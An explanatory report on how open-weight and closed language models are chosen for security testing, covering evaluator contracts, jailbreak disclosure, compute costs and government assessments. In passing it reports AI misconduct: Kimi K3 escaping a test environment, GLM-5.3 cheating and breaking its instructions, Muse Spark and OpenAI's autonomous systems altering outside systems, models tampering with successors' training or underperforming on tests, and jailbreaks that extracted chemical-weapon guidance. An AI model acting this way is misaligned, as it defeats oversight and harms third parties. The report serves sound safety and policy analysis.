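*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using products such as ChatGPT and Gemini in the hundreds of millions. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for open-weight models, because their developers can count downloads but not users. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b could represent far fewer than 3 million people or far more. An automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a company may download it once and build it into an app for thousands of customers who don't know which model they are using.

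Use of open-weight models is also spread across a huge number of versions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites an estimate that people upload one to two thousand models a day to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. A flaw in ChatGPT may affect millions of people, and OpenAI can fix it for all of them once someone finds it, whereas finding a flaw in one modified copy of Llama may help very few people.

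Popularity is a good reason to test a product for harm to its ordinary users, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm. It is a much weaker reason to test for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose any model. A criminal who wants help with hacking has no reason to choose ChatGPT for its popularity, and has some reason to avoid a service that can ban their account.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes attackers making this kind of choice. About a week after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. At the time, GLM-5.2 would have ranked well below ChatGPT by number of users. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who had seen the discussions, added that much AI-generated malware in circulation still wasn't very good.

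### GPT became the standard comparison

ChatGPT was the first language model many people tried, and Stoltz and colleagues still call OpenAI's tools the "prototypical encounter" with the technology. Researchers got into the habit of measuring other models against GPT. Some objected early, including Anna Rogers, who studies language processing and argued in 2023 that closed models should not become a baseline that every paper has to include. The programmer Simon Willison quotes her proposed rule in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

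Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, found that the habit was also spoiling the tests. They reviewed 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between November 2022 and October 2023. In 90 of them, the researchers typed their test questions into the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's terms allowed the company to train on what users wrote. That exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets. Some researchers also supplied the correct answers, either as worked examples or when asking ChatGPT to grade text against a reference answer.

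Balloccu and colleagues showed that OpenAI could have trained on this material, but not that it did. If it did, GPT had an advantage over models whose developers had never seen the questions. Some comparisons were also unfair because researchers had run the open models on a whole benchmark and GPT on only a sample of it.

A security benchmark can become outdated in the same way. A developer that sees the attack prompts can block those particular prompts, which is good for its customers, but the next team to use the benchmark will then get a result that makes the model look more secure than it is. So testing a closed model heavily does not automatically mean we understand it better.

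*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the main archive of research on language processing, published between 2018 and June 2026. Of the papers published since 2023, nearly half used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95% of those used an OpenAI model.

OpenAI's lead is far too large for capability to explain. GPT-3.5-turbo alone appeared in 3,513 papers, more than the 3,383 for all of Anthropic's models together, even though OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in the same month as GPT-3.5-turbo. Price explains part of this, since GPT-3.5-turbo was much cheaper than GPT-4, but familiarity must explain much of the rest.

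Claude has never had the same status in research as GPT. Meta's open-weight models appeared in 15,126 papers in the archive, more than four times as many as Anthropic's. Of the papers since 2023, 53.6% used an open-weight model and 47.8% used a closed one from the three big companies.

Researchers also favour certain open-weight models, which tend to be small. Models with seven or eight billion parameters account for 44% of the mentions for which Dong and colleagues could establish a size. Researchers can therefore use open-weight models constantly and still learn little about the ones that worry security researchers, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

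Like Dunivin's figures, these figures count uses of a model, not tests of it. A paper that uses GPT to grade the answers of three Llama models adds to GPT's total, although the researchers tested only Llama.

GPT's dominance is fading as researchers take up open-weight models. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin attributes the recent growth to the arrival of good Chinese models, since use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. Instead of using GPT, Dong and colleagues extracted the model names with Google's open-weight Gemma and then checked the results with Alibaba's Qwen.

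Recent replies to Rogers's question are more specific about when a closed model is suitable. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for what they call an existence proof. If a tester persuades ChatGPT to explain how to make a nerve agent, that shows it can happen, even if OpenAI changes the model the next day. Measuring how often it happens, or comparing ChatGPT with another model, requires a version that stays fixed and some way to separate the model from the filters around it. They know of no closed provider that offers the necessary guarantees. They cite a test of identifying prime numbers, on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% in three months of 2023.

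The evidence also goes out of date as providers retire their models. Among the papers that used closed models from the three big companies, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the provider has since deprecated (marked for retirement), and about a third relied on one that it has already shut down. Only 14% of the mentions included an exact version.

This criticism is strongest when researchers use GPT as a standard for judging something else, and weaker when they are studying GPT itself, as security researchers often are. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT is safe has to test ChatGPT, even if OpenAI makes that inconvenient. Dong and colleagues make the same exception for papers that probe newly released systems.

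### A failure in ChatGPT makes news

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a method for automatically finding strings of text that make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. The method calculates how small changes to the text would affect the answer, which requires access to the model's parameters. The researchers therefore developed their attacks on open-weight models. Some of the same strings also worked on closed services, including ChatGPT and, much less often, Claude. The work became known mainly as a way to break famous chatbots.

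Emphasising the closed models made good scientific sense because many people had assumed that keeping the parameters private would protect a model from this kind of attack, and the results showed that it did not always do so. But the emphasis also hid where the work had happened. OpenAI and Anthropic could block the published strings, whereas nobody could do that for every copy of the open-weight models. A headline about a little-known model with the same weakness would have interested far fewer readers.

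A lot of research depends on open weights in this way. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles collected more than 250 publications that needed access to a model's parameters. When such a study ends with a demonstration on ChatGPT, readers may remember it as a test of ChatGPT.

### GLM and Kimi become news themselves

By the summer of 2026, open-weight models were making security headlines even without a connection to ChatGPT. Axios covered GLM-5.2 as a hacking threat in June. NIST, the US standards agency, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, and Shen's article in the *South China Morning Post* followed the next day. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported AISI's estimate of the gap between open-weight and frontier models to a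 general audience.

Reporters also covered models' misbehaviour during testing. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the American firm Frontier Security, Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment. The newspaper noted similar incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, October 2026) covered tests in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but also violated its instructions.

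Much of this coverage still used GPT and Claude as the standard for comparison. Axios compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June, and GLM-5.3 with their successors in August. Rivalry between the United States and China was also part of the appeal. Both Axios headlines identified the model as Chinese, as did those in the *South China Morning Post* and *The Straits Times*.

More coverage did not always give a more accurate picture. In its June article, Axios cited two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, which had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can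 be correct, because the companies tested narrower skills, but someone who read only the Axios article would have thought the gap had closed.

The numbers in August came from Z.ai itself, which reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios also found evidence that an open-weight model could help defenders. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help.

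Almost all of this attention went to a few flagship models from Chinese companies, usually within weeks of their release. Reporters rarely cover the small Llama and Qwen models that appear in many research papers, or the thousand or more models that people upload to Hugging Face on a typical day.

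## How do access, contracts and computing costs steer evaluators?

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model once its developer has published it. To test a closed model before release, an evaluator needs the developer's permission, which often comes with technical help and an offer of payment. These arrangements draw specialist evaluators towards closed models but also let developers limit what the evaluators publish.

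### From invitation to system card

Outside testing before release depends largely on whether AI companies choose to cooperate, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide for themselves when to bring in evaluators and how deeply to involve them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the work outside evaluators do once the company invites them. After agreeing with OpenAI on the kind of work, an evaluator may investigate a dangerous ability with its own methods or review experiments that OpenAI has already run. OpenAI also asks specialists to try realistic scenarios. For GPT-5, it gave a panel of experts a version that never refuses requests, and they judged how much its help with biology would benefit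 a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and gets access to an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before release. Groups that tested GPT-5 for hacking and biological risks received versions with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

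OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, either in money or by covering some of the cost of using its models, though some decline the payment. The company says payment never depends on the results.

Evaluators must get OpenAI's approval before publishing anything, and OpenAI checks the text for accuracy and confidential information. OpenAI regularly puts a summary in the system card, and some evaluators publish a longer report of their own, as the research group METR and the security company Irregular did for GPT-5.

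OpenAI's published contract excerpts show how much this approval covers. In one, OpenAI's confidential information includes everything an unreleased model produces, along with any work the evaluator bases on it. Another is looser, because confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets and doesn't apply to noncommercial research on a publicly released version. Under that wording, an evaluator who found a problem in an early checkpoint could repeat the test on the public model and publish the result if the problem was still there.

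Even terms like these improve on earlier practice. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an essay written when such testing was just beginning, quotes METR's description of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. METR had received some non-public access and free computing, but only in informal pilots and with no commitment that the access would continue.

### Evaluators inside the company

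Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently, outsiders with early access often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and some of the worst failures could happen during that time, such as the model tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems as a failure that a final test couldn't have caught, because it arose much earlier in development.

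In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

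In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said that this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

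This access is limited, but it includes things that nobody gets by downloading a model. Apollo will see selected training data, unreleased checkpoints, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged. The weights of an open-weight model reveal very little about how its developer supervised it in training or what it did inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. An evaluator needs a company's cooperation to do this, whether or not the company publishes its weights.

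### Who pays, and who decides

In September, NPR examined the growth of outside testing and found many open questions about the evaluators' independence (Huo, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Money is the obvious concern, because an evaluator that earns much of its income from a few developers has a reason to keep them happy, even if no single payment depends on a result.

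The nonprofit Transluce has dealt with part of the problem by refusing payment, but it still depends on OpenAI in other ways, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. It must approve the staff who take part, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model.

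The agreement lets Transluce tell the public which access it asked for and didn't get, and whether redactions affected its conclusions. A complete version of its findings also goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar protections that Apollo negotiated. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

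Goodfire's role is less independent because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's rules for the programme include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

In September OpenAI set out principles for outside assessments that would give developers time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them and let developers request redactions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that the company also wants evaluators to challenge its assumptions and check whether its teams followed their own safety conditions. A delay makes sense if publishing a flaw would help attackers before the developer can fix it, but there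 is less reason to delay a finding that a team ignored its own safety conditions.

Developers' control over access probably threatens evaluators' independence more than payment does. An evaluator can turn down a fee and raise money elsewhere, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased closed model. A developer that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time. Invited evaluators can still produce unflattering work. NPR describes a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, which alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation.

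### What closed developers can forbid

Researchers who aren't invited to test a closed model before its release have to wait until it comes out and then follow the developer's rules. Many of the most useful security tests break those rules because they involve trying to obtain harmful answers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues warned that the fear of losing an account or being sued was discouraging legitimate research. They asked AI companies to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith.

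Researchers were still asking for better protection in 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, note that existing promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their normal channels for reporting security flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way to report them. Both companies run bug bounties, which pay people who find flaws, for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign an NDA. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing even jailbreaks it has already fixed without its permission.

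The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others after reporting it to the first.

Other companies offered even less. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no space to explain how a jailbreak works.

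Barton-Cooper and Gleave did find one good example. Anthropic set up a separate programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5, after the US government reportedly got access to the model suspended because of its hacking abilities. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. They can also warn other affected companies, and they can publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, but it shows that a closed developer can accept them without silencing the people who submit them.

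Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, so he is criticising companies whose cooperation his organisation needs. That makes the criticism more credible, although both authors would benefit from better terms for outside testers. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and don't guarantee that they will act on them.

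Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine avoids most of these problems, since the developer has no account to suspend. OpenAI reviewed Irregular's report on GPT-5 before publication, whereas Irregular hosted GLM-5.2 itself for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

But this freedom begins only on release day, too late for a bad result to stop the release. Delaying publication of a flaw also achieves less, because the developer can't fix the copies that people already have.

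### Open-weight developers can invite evaluators too

To find out whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight model, to be dangerous at biology or hacking, the company's staff first tried to do it themselves. OpenAI then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside evaluators, who suggested improvements. It changed the final experiment in response, and published which suggestions it had accepted and why it had rejected the rest.

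The evaluators reviewed OpenAI's experiment rather than running their own. OpenAI's reason was that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for large-scale retraining. That is plausible, but the arrangement meant that outsiders depended on OpenAI to choose and carry out the attacks.

Z.AI also let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. These two cases show that a developer planning an open-weight release can still give evaluators time to influence it. Early access is arguably more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw the model after release.

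### Fitting the model into memory

After release, the main obstacle for an independent tester may be hardware. Large models normally run on accelerators, specialised chips with their own fast memory, and the model's weights need to fit in that memory. A simple multiplication gives the minimum:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 750 GB at one byte per parameter. A common type of server has eight accelerators. If each has 80 GB of memory, the total is 640 GB, which is about 110 GB too little for the weights alone. A tester would need at least ten of these accelerators, which means a second server and software that splits the model between the two.

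| Model | Parameters | Weights at one byte each | 80 GB accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small Llama or Qwen model | 8 billion | 8 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 120 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | about 750 billion | 750 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 35 |

*Minimum numbers, counting only the weights.*

The actual memory requirement is higher because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. This can take a lot of memory in a hacking test, where the text may include hours of commands and results. Retraining takes several times as much memory because the software has to store extra numbers for every weight it adjusts.

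Testers can reduce the memory needed by storing the weights less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up 375 GB and fits on one eight-accelerator server with memory left over. But rounding the weights can change the model's answers, so results from the compressed copy may not apply to the original. Testers who can get newer accelerators with more memory can run the model without compressing it.

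Models with seven or eight billion parameters are common in research papers partly because they need little hardware. A graduate student can run one on a single accelerator, retrain it overnight and start again if something goes wrong. The same experiment on Kimi K3 would take enough equipment to fill a small data centre.

### Renting someone else's copy

Evaluators can run many tests without owning or renting a whole server. Cloud companies run popular open-weight models and charge for each token processed, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their closed models. Many customers share the machines, so a tester who sends a few thousand requests pays for only a small fraction of the machines' time.

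In AISI's long hacking tests, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimated that a run of the same length would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices.

These prices are for a fixed amount of text, regardless of how far the model gets. Short tasks that both models always solved allow a fairer comparison, and GLM-5.2 was still cheaper on those, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The estimates leave out the cost of staff who build the tests and read the transcripts. AISI also ran the open-weight models through companies other than their developers, so it may have paid a different amount.

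Even if the true costs were several times higher, they would be small for a funded research group. Computing costs are a weak reason to leave DeepSeek out of a comparison in which the tester only sends requests and reads the answers, though they are a good reason not to retrain a giant model or study its internal workings.

Testing a hosted copy is cheaper, but the copy may not behave like the downloaded weights. The host may store the weights less precisely to save memory, use different software, shorten the model's answers, or add hidden instructions to every request. Some hosts run filters, and any host can change its settings between tests. Hosts also have their own terms of use, so a researcher who sends harmful requests could lose an account here too.

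Suppose a downloaded model answers 30 of 50 harmful requests, an attack success rate of 60%. A host adds a filter that blocks 20 of those 30 answers. Someone who tests the hosted service will report 20%, which is correct for the host's customers but only a third of the rate for an attacker who downloads the model. Compression can also distort a capability evaluation, since a less precise copy may fail at tasks that the original could do.

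A tester can guard against this by running a sample of the same requests on the published weights and comparing the answers. That still takes suitable hardware, but only for a few hours. At a minimum, a report on a hosted model should name the host, the date, the exact version, and any compression or filters the host discloses.

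## Which models do governments test?

Governments test both kinds of model, but usually at different times. The United States asks to see leading closed models from American companies before release, and it tests leading Chinese open-weight models around or after their release. American open-weight models get the least official attention. The federal pre-release review doesn't cover them, and the government's published assessments have included them only for comparison with Chinese ones.

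### The framework of 4 August

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary scheme in which AI companies would let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Officials presented the resulting framework on 4 August at White House meetings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

The White House didn't publish its AI framework, so outsiders know about it from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release.

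A developer with a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. Officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible. Several agencies take part in the review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment. A detailed log records who uses it, and the developer's own staff have limited access. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a benchmarking process that may be classified. Her source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

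By the time of a review this late, a company may already have been using the model internally for months, a weakness Apollo Research described in outside testing generally. The limit on staff access would address only the final 30 days of that use.

The word "closed" is also hard to apply when a company releases a model's weights after launch. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service before releasing the weights, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3. An American company that did this would have a closed model on launch day and an open-weight one two weeks later. Nolan found that companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit their models or what would happen if they did.

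### Where the exclusion stood in December

At the same August meetings, officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, Mitchell reported the next day in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Citing American media, China's state news agency Xinhua gave a similar account in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models"). In it, people familiar with the plan said exempt models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

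By early December 2026 the administration had announced no such extension. It hadn't published the framework either, so it could have changed it without saying so. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent the president a coalition letter on 9 September asking for the framework's release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret the next day, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

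Two later events might have settled the matter, but neither did so publicly. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Two of the six, Meta and Nvidia, publish weights, so auditors could examine how they handle open releases. Such audits would check the companies but wouldn't give the government 30 days of access to a model.

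The second event was a report on 20 November by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China. They had spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and the committees took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairs concluded that these models were already widespread in the American economy. They also found the models hard to track, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They warned that the models' behaviour could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

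The chairs' proposals deal mainly with use and supply, under headings such as "Know What Is Running" and "Build the American Alternative". The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A ban on use could protect a federal agency from a bad model, but it wouldn't measure how dangerous the model is in the hands of an attacker.

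### Is there a good reason to leave open models out?

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exclusion of open-weight models from federal testing in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). The developer of a closed model controls the model, its safeguards and its release date, so reviewers have a specific system to examine. After an open-weight release, people retrain the model, compress it, connect it to tools and produce thousands of variants. Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and still give users a false impression of government approval.

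He is right about safeguards, which a user can remove in that time, but his argument is weaker for capabilities. If a model can break into a corporate network when its developer finishes it, most of the variants that matter to an attacker will be able to do so too. The government can therefore test the original to learn roughly the least that a skilled user could get from it. Developers also update closed models after review, and nobody takes that as a reason not to review them.

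Oktenli wants open-weight models to be tested too. He would have developers publish repeatable capability tests, along with hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that let anyone check whether a copy matches the original. He would concentrate government testing on complete systems, including the passwords, browsers and networks a model can reach. Testing complete systems makes sense for a hospital or a power company, but attackers won't submit theirs.

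The next defence concerns competition. Oktenli expects large companies to absorb the legal costs of a federal review more easily than small developers, and expects China to gain from anything that slows American open releases. Supporters of open-weight models argued more broadly in an August letter published by Microsoft (2026) that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem, not on any single frontier model. Nvidia had also been lobbying. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the August briefing, according to Mitchell.

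The cost argument is odd for a voluntary scheme, since a small company could decline. It makes more sense if companies feel they can't refuse, and there is reason to think they do. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because any company that doesn't cooperate faces the threat of export controls. But Nolan reports that some of the firms the exclusion should help fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". An optional review would suit those firms better than exclusion.

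The most practical defence is that Chinese developers wouldn't volunteer for testing anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. He sees restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing. The Trump administration had considered other measures, including trade restrictions and an order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches.

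This is why the framework would do little about Kimi K3, but it isn't a reason for Washington to turn away an American company that wants a review. Some cooperation with Chinese developers is also possible, since Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta as an example to argue against excluding open-weight models from the review. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model. During a security test, it got onto the internet through a contractor's configuration error and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from review for that reason.

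The comparison is a good one because Meta developed the models and they are closely related. If anything, it understates the problem, since Meta could still restrict or withdraw a closed model after a bad review.

The other main objection, from Nolan, is that the exclusion leaves out the models Washington worries about most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that are nearly as capable as the best American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones. He took the exclusion as a sign that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

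MacCarthy is less convincing about what should happen when an open-weight model fails. He proposes a ban, enforced through download sites such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that host models. Those businesses must obey American law, so a ban would stop most ordinary companies from using the model, but a determined criminal needs only one copy, from anywhere in the world. He accepts that foreign hosts are the weak point and wants an agreement with China to deal with them.

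He also argues that open models should not be exempt just because their safeguards can be removed, since people can also get around closed models' safeguards by fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning supports his point, but distillation means training a new model on an old one's answers, which leaves the original service and its filters unchanged.

On balance, the case for excluding all open-weight models is weak. The Chinese models need a different arrangement, but an American developer about to release a powerful model's weights needs an early warning more than a closed developer does, and the framework could offer one without making it compulsory.

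### Testing Chinese models after release

The US government's main evaluator, CAISI, tests open-weight models and publishes far more about them than about closed ones. It is part of NIST and has been called CAISSI since the autumn. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and assesses the systems of American and "adversary" developers, including for hidden malicious behaviour.

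The agreements mostly concern closed models before release. In May 2026, for example, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the centre, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The centre has also published a series of reports on Chinese models. In his AI Action Plan, Trump told the centre to evaluate these models, and Congress gave NIST $10 million to do so in the 2026 financial year, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* (2026).

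| Model | Released or announced | CAISI result published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 4 months |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 6 weeks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | about a month at most |
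| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK AI Security Institute) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |

*Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's about two weeks after announcing the model.*

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One of the four was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which CAISI also used as a reference in its test of Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI has published no assessment devoted to an American open-weight model or to a French model such as Mistral Large 3, so it seems to choose models more by the developer's country than by whether the weights are available.

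The US government examines closed models at a different stage from open-weight ones, and the results usually stay with the developer or reach the public as a few lines in a system card. For open-weight models, the public gets the tests, the scores and often the method. A count of these public reports alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the government neglects closed models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what testing a model involves. The centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, because Z.ai's service and other companies' hosted copies might give different results. It used a compressed version, which appeared to be the one Z.ai offers customers. To check that compression and settings hadn't made the model perform worse, the centre first repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching scores. It then measured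 the model's ability in software engineering, science, mathematics and hacking, tried to make it follow an attacker's hidden instructions, and checked which dangerous requests it would refuse. The centre finished on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published the result nine days later.

The British and American testers published their Kimi K3 result before the weights were due, which limited its detail. Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed them to run only a selection of hacking tests. NIST based its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so it gave the estimate a wider margin of error than those for the other models. The testers also ran Kimi K3 ten times in The Last Ones, the simulated company network used in the British tests. These tests were enough to establish that the model was well behind the leading American models, but they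 didn't cover biology and couldn't show what someone might do with the weights.

Other governments publish evaluations on a similar schedule. UK AISI published its comparison in July, the month after GLM-5.2 came out. Japan's AI Safety Institute released its evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code on 30 October, about two months after the weights came out, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

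Government testing can also lag behind new releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. In early December, the latest model assessment on NIST's list was still for GLM-5.3, although the British institute had already tested the newer Kimi model.

### What can a late result still change?

When CAISI finished evaluating GLM-5.2 on 8 July, Z.ai could still have added filters to its own service or trained the next version differently, but it couldn't do anything about the copies people had already downloaded. The evaluation took three weeks, which is quick for this kind of work, but hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how to jailbreak the model about two weeks before it ended.

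The delay matters less when a model spreads slowly. Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded from Hugging Face only a tenth as often in its first month as DeepSeek R1 was in its own, so CAISI's report probably reached many companies before they had chosen a model. By the time of the DeepSeek report in September, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and some companies would have had to replace a model they were already using.

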